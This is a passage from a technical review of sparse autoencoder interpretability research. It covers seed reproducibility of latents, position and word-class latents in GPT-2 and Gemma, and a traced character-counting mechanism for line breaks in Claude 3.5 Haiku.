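Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the reference SAE, and $d_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in run $k$.

The mean rate was about 0.75, but relatively few latents had intermediate rates. Many returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). About half of the latents were stable and about 10 per cent were unstable.

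| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation density | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions containing "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions containing "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Effective rank of decoder directions (of 768) | about 620 | about 450 to 500 |

Unstable latents also mattered less for reconstruction. The team deleted random groups of latents from the reconstructions, taking four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are less dense. Deleting the unstable latents barely reduced the variance captured, while deleting the stable ones reduced it much more. When the language model ran on the altered reconstructions, deleting stable latents also harmed its next-token predictions much more than deleting unstable ones.

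Stable latents scored higher on description tests, and perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among them. Descriptions of unstable latents were more often about spelling, capital letters and punctuation. For example, one unstable latent responded to "wr" at the start of words, while a stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents in 88 of 100 cases using only their descriptions.

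Whether a latent reappears when the SAE is retrained with a new seed provides information that its description score does not. When the team trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, but latents could still get high description scores.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in another run, but as a group they occupied the same region. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as the other run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to pick out unstable directions in one dictionary worked nearly as well on another.

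The region is "lower-rank" only by comparison, since its effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, is 450 out of 768. A random subspace of that size would capture 59 per cent of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap between runs is expected by chance. The classifier result is harder to explain by the region's size alone, because the classifier had to separate unstable directions from all the others in the same space.

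Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that a shared subspace can cause this kind of instability. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 unrestricted directions reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared at a rate of about 0.25. The dictionaries still recovered a similar subspace for those 20 directions. The researchers caution that this does not prove every unstable latent in a language model has the same cause.

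There is some evidence that unstable directions are useful. In one experiment, a dictionary was built from the most reproducible latents of many runs and then trained briefly. Some latents moved towards directions with lower reappearance rates, presumably because those directions improved the reconstruction.

### Rare latents and dense latents

Most unstable latents activate rarely. Their mean density of 0.18 per cent is below the dictionary's overall mean of 0.39 per cent and far below the 10 per cent threshold for a dense latent. The reference dictionary has roughly 1,600 unstable latents, and fewer than 30 could be dense without pushing the mean above 0.18 per cent.

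The latents that reproduce poorly are therefore mostly not the dense ones, and the two problems probably have partly different causes. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is too small to have one for every word fragment, so the starting weights may determine which fragments get a latent. For dense latents, the starting weights may instead determine which directions the latents take within a subspace that every run covers.

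*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares nine SAEs trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The latents that fired least often had no counterpart in any other run, while those that fired most often had one in all eight others. But many latents without a counterpart fired more often than some latents found in every run.

The most frequently active latents recur across seeds, which seems to conflict with the workshop result. They may recur partly because the data firmly determine the axes of some dense latents. For instance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same two context-position latents in GPT-2 small.

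The matching threshold may also hide disagreement between runs. In the plane above, each latent of the second run has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a latent of the first, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all of them as matches. When a plane contains two perpendicular opposite pairs, no rotation can bring a latent's highest cosine similarity below 0.707. In three dimensions it can fall to 0.58, and in ten to 0.32. A 0.7 threshold can therefore count rotated axes as matches when the dense subspace divides into small blocks of one or two variables.

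In a blog post about SAEs trained with different seeds, the research group EleutherAI reports that latents with low description scores fire more often, whether or not they have a close match in the other run. So poor reproducibility also doesn't explain why frequent latents are hard to describe.

### When two latents count as the same

The measured share of latents that reappear under a new seed depends heavily on what counts as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to match the same one, though requiring one-to-one matches hardly changed their result. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* also requires the encoder directions to agree, with both similarities at 0.7 or higher. By that standard, two Pythia-160M dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their latents, and two larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B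 shared 30 per cent.

Agreement between directions still doesn't guarantee that two latents fire on the same text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity of decoder directions and similarity of activations can vary independently, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. One latent might write a direction only in recipes and another might write the same direction only in news stories. Their decoder similarity would be 1, but they would never fire together. If the two latents have the values $u_t$ and $v_t$ on token $t$, their activation similarity is

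$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

which is 0 for latents that never fire together and 1 for latents whose values are always in the same proportion.

Li (2026) uses a stricter criterion in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*: removing either latent should change the network's output in nearly the same way. Li tested this on SAEs for two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

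The same comparison at the layer where the SAE operates has a simple formula. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the ratio of the second latent's overall strength to the first's, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

The error is at least $1 - (c\rho)^2$ for any value of $r$, so it can be 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder similarity of exactly 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if they always fire together. Li found that this comparison, which requires less computation, incorrectly predicted the output result for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs in the first set of test images.

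Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed the output test, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Almost no pairs passed in the control experiments, which used random directions, artificial activations or shuffled matches. The share was lowest where the average latent was densest:

| Model and layer | Latents | Mean density | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 9.0% | 12% |
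| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 3.6% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2.5% | 70% |

This fits the idea that the learned latents can vary more between seeds when many latents are active together. But the three settings also differ in other ways, so they don't establish that density is the cause.

Latents from different runs can also match partially. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a weight proportional to its mean squared activation, then assign the weights in one dictionary to similar latents in the other. In a small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's weight. The second latent evidently covers most of what the first does and much more.

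Across three larger models, the weakest latents together held 10 per cent of the weight but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the disagreement between runs. The strongest latents, which held half the weight, accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent. Strong latents are not always dense, but this too suggests that much of the disagreement comes from latents that contribute little to the reconstruction.

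### Whether more data helps

Training on more data makes dictionaries more reproducible, but the gains shrink. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, while the stable share kept rising, but more slowly.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the training objective. At a similar sparsity, it was 0.3 per cent with ReLU and an L1 penalty, compared with 9.8 per cent with TopK. This agrees with the plane example, but the L1 dictionary also captured less of the variance, 83 per cent compared with 89 per cent for TopK.

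Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's latents have stabilised. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million, though reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 25 million. Two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, from a ReLU SAE, have the same index number in both dictionaries. This suggests that those runs began from the same weights, so agreement between different seeds might be lower.

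*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction seemed to have converged with limited computation while the similarity of decoder directions across seeds was within 1.5 per cent of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement in activations and effects lagged behind.

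Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents if several conditions hold. One is identifiability, meaning that the objective has only one best dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents. Dense variables can violate this condition. If two sets of axes for a plane give the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents, the TopK objective does not favor either set, however many tokens the SAE is trained on.

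## Comparing activations with position, word class and spelling

Researchers can use retraining to show that a dictionary reliably finds a subspace, but not to determine what the directions in that subspace represent. For a few properties of text, such as a token's position or part of speech, they already know the correct value for every token and can compare it directly with a latent's activity. Position in GPT-2 small is the clearest case because the model receives it as a separate vector that researchers can look up.

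### Every possible input to GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and another for each of 1,024 positions. Before the first layer, the residual stream is the sum of the two, $x = e_w + q_t$ for token $w$ at position $t$. That gives about 51 million possible activations, few enough to compute all of them. An SAE trained on these activations should ideally separate the token vector from the position vector, both of which are known exactly.

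An SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on contexts of 128 tokens, comes close. Almost every latent responds either to the token or to the position, and hardly any respond to both. A simple score picks out the position latents. It averages latent $i$'s activation over the whole vocabulary at each position, then takes the highest of those averages:

$$\max_{t}\ \frac{1}{V}\sum_{w=1}^{V} f_i(e_w + q_t)$$

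where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Only about 50 latents stand out. Changing the token barely alters their activity, and together they cover all 128 positions. The first few positions each have a latent to themselves, sometimes several, while later latents each cover a range.

GPT-2's position vectors explain this pattern. The earliest vectors point in clearly different directions, but neighbouring later ones point in almost the same direction, so one latent can represent several of them with little loss. These latents need not be dense, unlike Gao and colleagues' two context-position latents, because a latent would have to cover 13 of the 128 positions to be active on 10 per cent of tokens.

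The model certainly represents position here, but its position vectors change smoothly from one token to the next, so the boundaries between ranges come from the SAE. A label such as "positions 48 to 72" could perfectly predict when a latent activates without describing the curve of position vectors that the latents divide into ranges.

### Why the latents fail after token 128

Past position 128 in a context, the same SAE's reconstructions become much worse than a random vector of similar length. Position latents fire as if the token were much earlier in the text. Latents for particular tokens also become unreliable. For example, one that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fires on the word fragment "leep" late in a context.

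Position latents misfire because their raw scores rise and fall almost like a sine wave as position increases. Suppose a latent's raw score at position $t$ is

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (t - 60)\big) - 0.9$$

and ReLU removes negative values. Within the training contexts, the latent is active only at positions 48 to 72, so it looks like a clean detector for that range. But the wave peaks again at position 240, and the latent is also active at positions 228 to 252. During training, it never met a token that would have penalised it for this.

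GPT-2 itself has no such difficulty, because it was trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens and has a vector for each position. The failure therefore comes from how the SAE was trained, and the latents do track a real variable. The SAE has no decoder directions for the unfamiliar position vectors, and its encoder was never trained to stop them from activating other latents. Training briefly on longer contexts might fix both problems. The same caution applies to Gao and colleagues' two latents, because their SAEs were also trained on short contexts.

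The failure on long contexts may be specific to models that add a position vector to the residual stream. Pythia and Gemma 2 instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors in attention by an angle that depends on position, so that attention scores reflect how far apart two tokens are. SAEs trained on Pythia don't seem to fail in the same way.

### Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context

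Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into classes by testing them against known quantities. Two further classes, which concern the model's uncertainty and the topic of a passage, depend on interventions. The others use these tests:

| Class | Known quantity | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Context position | Distance from the start of the input | Rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
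| Paragraph position | Distance from the last newline | Same |
| Sentence position | Distance from the last full stop | Same |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC above 0.75 |
| Alphabet | First character of the 100 tokens the latent promotes or suppresses most | At least 90 per cent the same |
| Principal component | Direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

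The position tests ran the model on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. They measured the Spearman correlation between the projection of each token's residual stream vector onto the latent's decoder direction and the token's distance from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, and latents that track the context appear throughout the model. At layer 5, for example, one latent responds to the beginnings of sentences and another to the beginnings of paragraphs.

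A rank correlation of 0.4 is a modest requirement, since a latent can pass when position accounts for only 16 per cent (0.4 squared) of the variation in the ranking of its projections. However, each class appears as a visible group of outliers, and the boundaries used to measure position are imperfect. A full stop in "Dr." or "3.5" resets the distance mid-sentence, which would lower the correlation even for a latent that tracked sentences perfectly.

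The correlation also uses the projection onto the latent's direction, and the latent's own activity may follow position less closely. Sun and colleagues chose the projection because they hypothesized that the direction carries the position signal even below the latent's JumpReLU threshold. The two latents in an antipodal pair have nearly opposite projections, so they should pass or fail together. Two position latents may therefore be evidence of only one line in the residual stream.

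Rank correlation can detect a steady rise or fall, but it can miss other patterns. A latent active only in the middle third of every context would have a correlation of zero with position, even though position would predict its activity perfectly. Rank correlation would probably miss most of the range latents in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

To test whether the layer 5 paragraph latent tracks newlines or paragraph breaks, Sun and colleagues inserted extra formatting newlines into a text. The latent did not respond to them and kept following the real paragraphs. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because newlines and paragraph breaks usually occur together, but it comes from a worked example rather than a count over many latents.

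Latents that track position in a sentence are harder to separate from those that track position in a paragraph. Most paragraphs end with a full stop, and latents that correlate strongly with one position also correlate strongly with the other. Sun and colleagues suggest that such latents may be linear combinations of the two related variables. Their chart gives each latent only one label and puts sentence position before paragraph position, so some latents that fit both appear only as sentence trackers. A better test would compare a latent's activation on the fifth word of a paragraph's first sentence with its activation on the fifth word of the third sentence. The two should be equal if the latent tracks only sentence position.

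### Content words

Sun and colleagues also compared dense latents with word class, using 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. For each latent, they measured how well the tags predicted whether it was active. Most single categories, such as verbs or prepositions, predicted this poorly. Nouns and proper nouns combined did better, as did a broad class of "meaningful words" made up of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. With this broad class, many dense latents in the early layers reached an AUC of about 0.8.

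AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When both the predictor and the outcome are yes-or-no, it reduces to the average of two shares:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{meaningful} \mid \text{active}) + P(\text{not meaningful} \mid \text{inactive})\Big]$$

A latent would score 0.8 if it fired on meaningful words 80 per cent of the time and if 80 per cent of the tokens it did not fire on were other words and punctuation.

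The maximum AUC depends on a latent's density. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words and a latent fires on nothing else. If its density is 10 per cent, it is inactive on most meaningful words, and its AUC can't exceed 0.78. The maximum rises to 0.86 at a density of 30 per cent and reaches 1 only at 50 per cent. An AUC of 0.8 could therefore come from a latent that fires only on meaningful words but misses some of them, or from one that misses fewer but also fires on other tokens.

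The class of meaningful words is also a compromise, because Sun and colleagues proposed it after narrower groupings failed to predict the latents well. Meaningful words tend to be longer and rarer than words such as "the" or "of", so the latents might track length or rarity instead. In one opposite pair at layer 2, the first latent fires on words that carry much of the meaning, while the second fires on function words and also on proper nouns, even though the proposed class includes proper nouns. Still, the content-word feature in Chen and Batson's transcoder is some independent evidence for the class.

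### First letters and the first principal component

Sun and colleagues identified the alphabet latents by testing their outputs instead of their inputs. They computed each latent's effect on next-token scores from the weights, as Liu and Deng did, then listed the 100 tokens whose scores it raises most and the 100 whose scores it lowers most. In layer 25, 114 latents had at least one list in which 90 per cent or more of the tokens began with the same character, and 21 of these latents were dense.

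Ninety matching initials out of 100 can't plausibly be a coincidence. The label is also more secure than most because only a final normalisation comes between layer 25 and the scores, so no later layer can change the latent's effect. The test shows what the latent does when it fires, but not why it fires on a given token.

The densities suggest that the relation is loose. Far fewer English words begin with U than with T, yet the U latent is active on 11 per cent of tokens and the T latent on 16 per cent. The U latent must often be active when the next token doesn't begin with U.

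Individual neurons offer a possible explanation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed and looked for neurons that fire on the same text in every model. It found many neurons late in the network that raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, and many at the very end that lower the scores of such a set. The neurons that lower a set's scores fire far more often when the next token is in that set. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and that several of them combine to adjust the model's confidence. A letter latent that also fired when its letter was plausible but uncertain would be active far more often than the letter appears.

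They also found neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, but these neurons respond to the current token, whereas the latents affect the prediction of the next one. GPT-2 and Gemma therefore both represent initial letters, but they may not use them in the same way.

The 93 sparse alphabet latents passed the same test as the 21 dense ones. Some of the sparse ones, such as the "br" latent, concern longer prefixes. Dense alphabet latents appear only in the last layer.

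The pair of latents that tracks the first principal component is much less informative. That component is a statistical summary of the activations, so matching it doesn't show what the model represents. Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret these latents, which fit none of the other classes.

### Position neurons

Position latents would be less convincing if they appeared only in SAEs. In fact, researchers had already found position in the individual neurons of language models. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Neurons in the MLP blocks of these models use ReLU, so each is either active or exactly zero. For each neuron, the researchers calculated the mutual information between activity and position,

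$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r_t\log\frac{r_t}{r} + (1-r_t)\log\frac{1-r_t}{1-r}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $t$, $r$ is its average over all positions, and $T$ is 2,048. A neuron counted as positional if $I$ exceeded 0.05.

This measure detects any dependence on position. The hypothetical latent that fires only in the middle third of a context, which rank correlation would miss, scores 0.64 with natural logarithms. The threshold is again fairly lenient, since a neuron active on 66 per cent of tokens in the first half of a context and 34 per cent in the second half would just pass.

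Many of the neurons were far above that level. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each respond to their own set of positions, and together they cover the whole context, with no neuron redundant. The patterns were the same on Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. These neurons resemble the range latents in GPT-2, but they are part of the language model itself. An SAE's choice of boundaries may therefore be arbitrary, but dividing position into ranges isn't unique to SAEs.

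Larger OPT models had no such finely tuned neurons and relied on broader ones, such as those active only before or after a certain position. Gurnee and colleagues found position neurons in the first three layers of GPT-2 medium, among the neurons that recur across seeds. The recurring neurons tended to fire less often than others, and the most frequently active neurons generally did not recur. These results therefore support position as a variable, but they don't give general support to units that are nearly always on.

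A third approach uses activation vectors directly, without neurons or latents. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) averaged a model's activation vectors at each position over many texts, which cancels most of the effect of their content. The averages form a smooth curve, often a spiral, in a few dimensions that are nearly at right angles to the directions that distinguish topics.

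Evidence for sentence position is older but less direct. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that many of the most important neurons in translation networks track a word's place in the sentence. But these networks usually translate one sentence at a time, so a word's place in the sentence is also its place in the whole input. Sun and colleagues believe their sentence and paragraph latents are new.

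### Whether a model uses position

These comparisons don't show whether later layers depend on the signal. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. Five attention heads near the start of the model write position information into the residual stream a second time, mostly in directions that the original position vectors do not use. Three of these heads attend mainly to the first token, by an amount that changes smoothly with position.

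The team removed the 20-dimensional subspace that holds this second record from the five heads' outputs and left the original position vectors in place. The model's loss rose by 0.0117 nats, so the probability it assigned to the correct next token fell by about 1.2 per cent on average. Removing the same subspace from heads that don't write position to it raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats, and removing a random subspace of equal size raised it by 0.0011. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers and very little for punctuation. GPT-2 therefore uses this record of position, though removing it has only a slight effect on ordinary text.

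The most direct test of position latents comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, trained SAEs on four models that add a position vector to each patch of a 14 × 14 grid. Each dictionary had 3,840 latents, of which 18 to 24 were position latents. In the main model, most of these covered a band of one or two rows or columns, and the bands tiled the grid in order. A latent that fired throughout a two-row band and nowhere else would have a density of 14 per cent.

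When Mannes and colleagues set only the row latents to zero, a linear probe's estimate of the row became much worse, while its estimate of the column remained accurate. They then swapped the latents' values between patches without changing the image. In one condition, each patch received the values from the same place in a different image, so the latents still indicated the correct position. This lowered the accuracy of the three models with a classifier by at most 0.7 percentage points. In the other condition, the values came from different places in the same image, and accuracy fell by a further 24 to 31 points.

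The swap keeps the latents' usual values, so the loss of accuracy must come mainly from the wrong positions they indicate. Correlation can't provide this kind of evidence. The latents don't contain all the position information, though. When the researchers zeroed all the position latents but kept the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, a probe could still identify a patch's exact position 57 to 93 per cent of the time.

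### Models that add no position vector

These results may not apply to the dense latents that Sun and colleagues classified, because those latents come from Gemma 2 2B, which uses rotary encoding. Mannes and colleagues found no comparable latents in vision transformers with rotary encoding. The SAEs were also less reliable in those models, where replacing the activations with their reconstructions by itself distorted the measure of position. Adler and colleagues looked for an early group of position heads in Gemma 2 2B and found none.

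Position can still reach the residual stream indirectly. The rotations encode only how far apart two patches are, but a model can compute absolute position from a landmark. In the rotary vision models, probes identified the row and column of patches at the image border with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 14 to 56 per cent for patches in the interior. A language model could use the start of a text in the same way.

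A transformer without position encoding still has access to a signal about position, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token receives a tenth of it at position 10 and a hundredth at position 100. The head's averages at positions 100 and 101 are also nearly identical, since they share 100 tokens. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy propose in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* that models can recover position from this similarity between neighbours. Voita and colleagues trained a small OPT model without position encoding and found that it still developed position neurons, though only the broader kinds.

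Context-position latents in Gemma are therefore unsurprising, but also weaker evidence than they seem. Zuo and colleagues found that the similarity pattern can appear in transformers with random weights. A latent could follow position because attention produces that pattern automatically, whether or not the model has learned to use it. Running the same correlation test on an untrained copy of Gemma would show how much of the signal comes from training.

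That objection is weaker for sentence and paragraph position. No encoding supplies these quantities, so the model has to derive them from punctuation, layout or meaning. The latent that did not respond to added newlines seems to depend on more than the newline characters. Sun and colleagues argue that a model needs to track how far into a sentence it is to predict the full stop. They tested the paragraph latent by changing the text, but did not intervene on the position latents. If their argument is right, holding the sentence-position direction at its usual value for early in a sentence should make the model less likely to predict a full stop where one is due.

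## A traced mechanism: how a language model counts characters in a line

Researchers have gone beyond correlation for a token's position within a line, tracing how a model computes and uses it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as source code, old emails and court rulings. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, but its input includes neither that number nor the length of each token.

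Suppose a passage has a limit of 50 characters per line, and the text so far ends with this line:

> element with atomic number 13, also called

The line has 42 characters, and the two lines above it have 49 and 47. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and its leading space would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit. The passage doesn't state the limit, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. The team wrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, and at every width Haiku predicted the newlines well by the third line.

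### From token lengths to a count

The team started with a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but has latents that can span several layers. They used it to trace which latents influenced the newline prediction in the example, then studied the parts of the model that connected those latents.

The count starts from token length, which the model's vectors for individual tokens already encode. Attention heads in the first two layers then add the lengths up. In a simplified version, a single head attends only to the last newline by default and moves a share $\alpha$ of its attention to each token after it. If the newline contributes nothing and token $j$ contributes its length $\ell_j$ along a fixed direction $v$, the head's output is

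$$\alpha\Big(\sum_j \ell_j\Big)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the output at "called" is $0.05 \times 42 = 2.1$ along $v$. Attention weights sum to 1, so this head could give a weight of 0.05 to at most 20 tokens.

Haiku splits the counting among several heads. One attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight. While it attends to the newline, it pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. Afterwards, it pushes the estimate towards 40, with a correction for whether the recent tokens are short or long. The word "called" is about eight tokens into its line, so this head's default of 40 is already close to the true count of 42. Other heads make this switch at different points in the line.

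Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The count is still approximate, and classifiers trained to read it after the second layer were typically off by about five characters.

### A curved path covered by ten latents

A linear probe can predict the count after the second layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the model represents the count along a twisting curve rather than a single direction. The team found the curve by averaging the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variance in these 150 averages. The curve is called a one-dimensional manifold because one number is enough to say where a point lies on it.

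A curve in a few dimensions can represent 150 counts with vectors of similar length while keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable. On a straight line with equal spacing, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, but the model normalises the length of its vectors before each layer uses them. Giving each count its own dimension would use too much of the residual stream. The curve's drawback is an effect called ringing, in which the similarity between two counts' vectors falls as the counts get further apart, becomes negative and then partly recovers.

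Ten latents cover this curve. Each is active over one range of character counts, with wider ranges at higher counts, and for most counts two are active at once. On "called", the two active latents have ranges of roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. The second range starts slightly above the true count, but by less than the typical error. Reconstructions from the ten latents alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

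The character count has a value on every token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe its subspace as densely active. But the dictionary represents the count with latents that are each active on only part of a line. A dense variable can therefore be represented without dense latents, and a search limited to latents above 10 per cent density could miss that variable.

### Comparing the count with the line width

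Newline tokens carry a second count, the width of the line they end. An attention head compares the two counts by taking the dot product of a vector from the current token and a vector from the earlier newline. In the residual stream, the directions for the two counts have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each character count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger line width. These boundary heads attend strongly to the newline when the current line is nearly full.

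A version with only two dimensions shows why the curve helps. Suppose the model stores a count $i$ as the point at angle $2^\circ \times i$ on a circle, and a width $k$ in the same way. If a head rotates the count by 16 degrees, the dot product is

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 8)\big)$$

which peaks when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the line width. If each count were a single number, the dot product would just be a multiple of $i \times k$, which keeps growing and has no peak.

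The peak is very broad, however. More dimensions can narrow it. The table uses a width of 50 and adds a second circle on which each character corresponds to 10 degrees, with the rotation adjusted to match:

| Count so far | First circle | Second circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.94 | −0.17 | 0.38 |
| 22 | 0.77 | −0.94 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The second circle makes 42 much easier to tell apart from 32, but it also produces a smaller peak at 6, which is a form of ringing. In Haiku, the softmax function, which turns scores into shares of attention, keeps such secondary peaks from mattering much.

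A single boundary head gives similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain, so it isn't precise enough. Haiku uses about three boundary heads with different offsets in each of several layers. Their outputs sum to another curve, which lies mostly in two dimensions and represents the number of characters remaining.

Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In the example, eight characters remain, so "aluminum" doesn't fit (it needs nine with its leading space), but "tin" does (it needs four). A boundary the team found from average activations predicted whether a newline came next in real text with an AUC of 0.91. The latent that most influences the prediction in the example fires when the next word is too long for the remaining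 space. Its two main inputs are a latent that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line.

The team did not work out some parts of the mechanism, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit.

### Changing the count and inducing errors

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the team removed the subspace containing the curve from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. Removing a subspace can also destroy unrelated variables that share it, but that should have made predictions of other tokens worse too.

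A more precise experiment changed the count without removing it. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$, the team replaced each activation $x$ at the end of the example line with

$$x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

for a range of values of $c$. They made the change in three adjacent early layers and adjusted the count on the previous token to match. Restricting the change to six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar swap worked for the number of characters remaining.

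The team also used the mechanism to find text that makes the model miscount. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attend to the characters "@@". In files that list changes to source code, "@@" marks a header, and a line count might sensibly start after it. The team inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the line lengths. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline, which it had originally given a probability of 0.79.

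They then tried 180 two-character insertions. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly delimiters from code, and insertions that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. "@@" also caused an error when they asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter. The error disappeared if the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, as if the count had restarted there. Predicting a new kind of mistake from the heads' behaviour is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a good fit to the text used to derive it.

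### Why the latents are confusing one at a time

The team first found dozens of latents that seemed to be vaguely about newlines or wrapped text. They saw how these latents differed only after measuring each one's activity on synthetic text with known line widths. Reading the passages on which the latents fired had not revealed the differences.

One family of latents responds to how much space remained when the previous line ended. In the example, the second line stopped at 47 characters, three short of the limit. The first word of the next line must have been too long for that gap, which gives the model some information about that word. Someone skimming examples would probably label all of these latents "newline".

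Even an accurate range for each latent leaves out part of the mechanism. A latent that peaks at a count of 45 may have the same value at 40 and at 50, so distinguishing those counts requires comparing its activity with that of neighbouring latents. Describing the ten latents separately also omits their order along the curve and how a boundary head can rotate the whole curve at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of understanding the pieces separately a "complexity tax".

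*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the point more generally. An SAE can represent a curve with a small group of latents that are all active along its whole length, or with latents that each cover one region. The paper found that in practice SAEs mix the two and often use more latents than necessary. Inspecting one of these latents alone may reveal no meaning or suggest a false one, and changing its value can push the activation off the curve.

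One proposed method looks for groups of latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. On artificial data with known curves, it recovered the groups belonging to each curve without using labels. Comparing decoder directions is not always enough to find these groups. Ringing is one likely reason, because latents from different parts of the same curve can point in very different directions.

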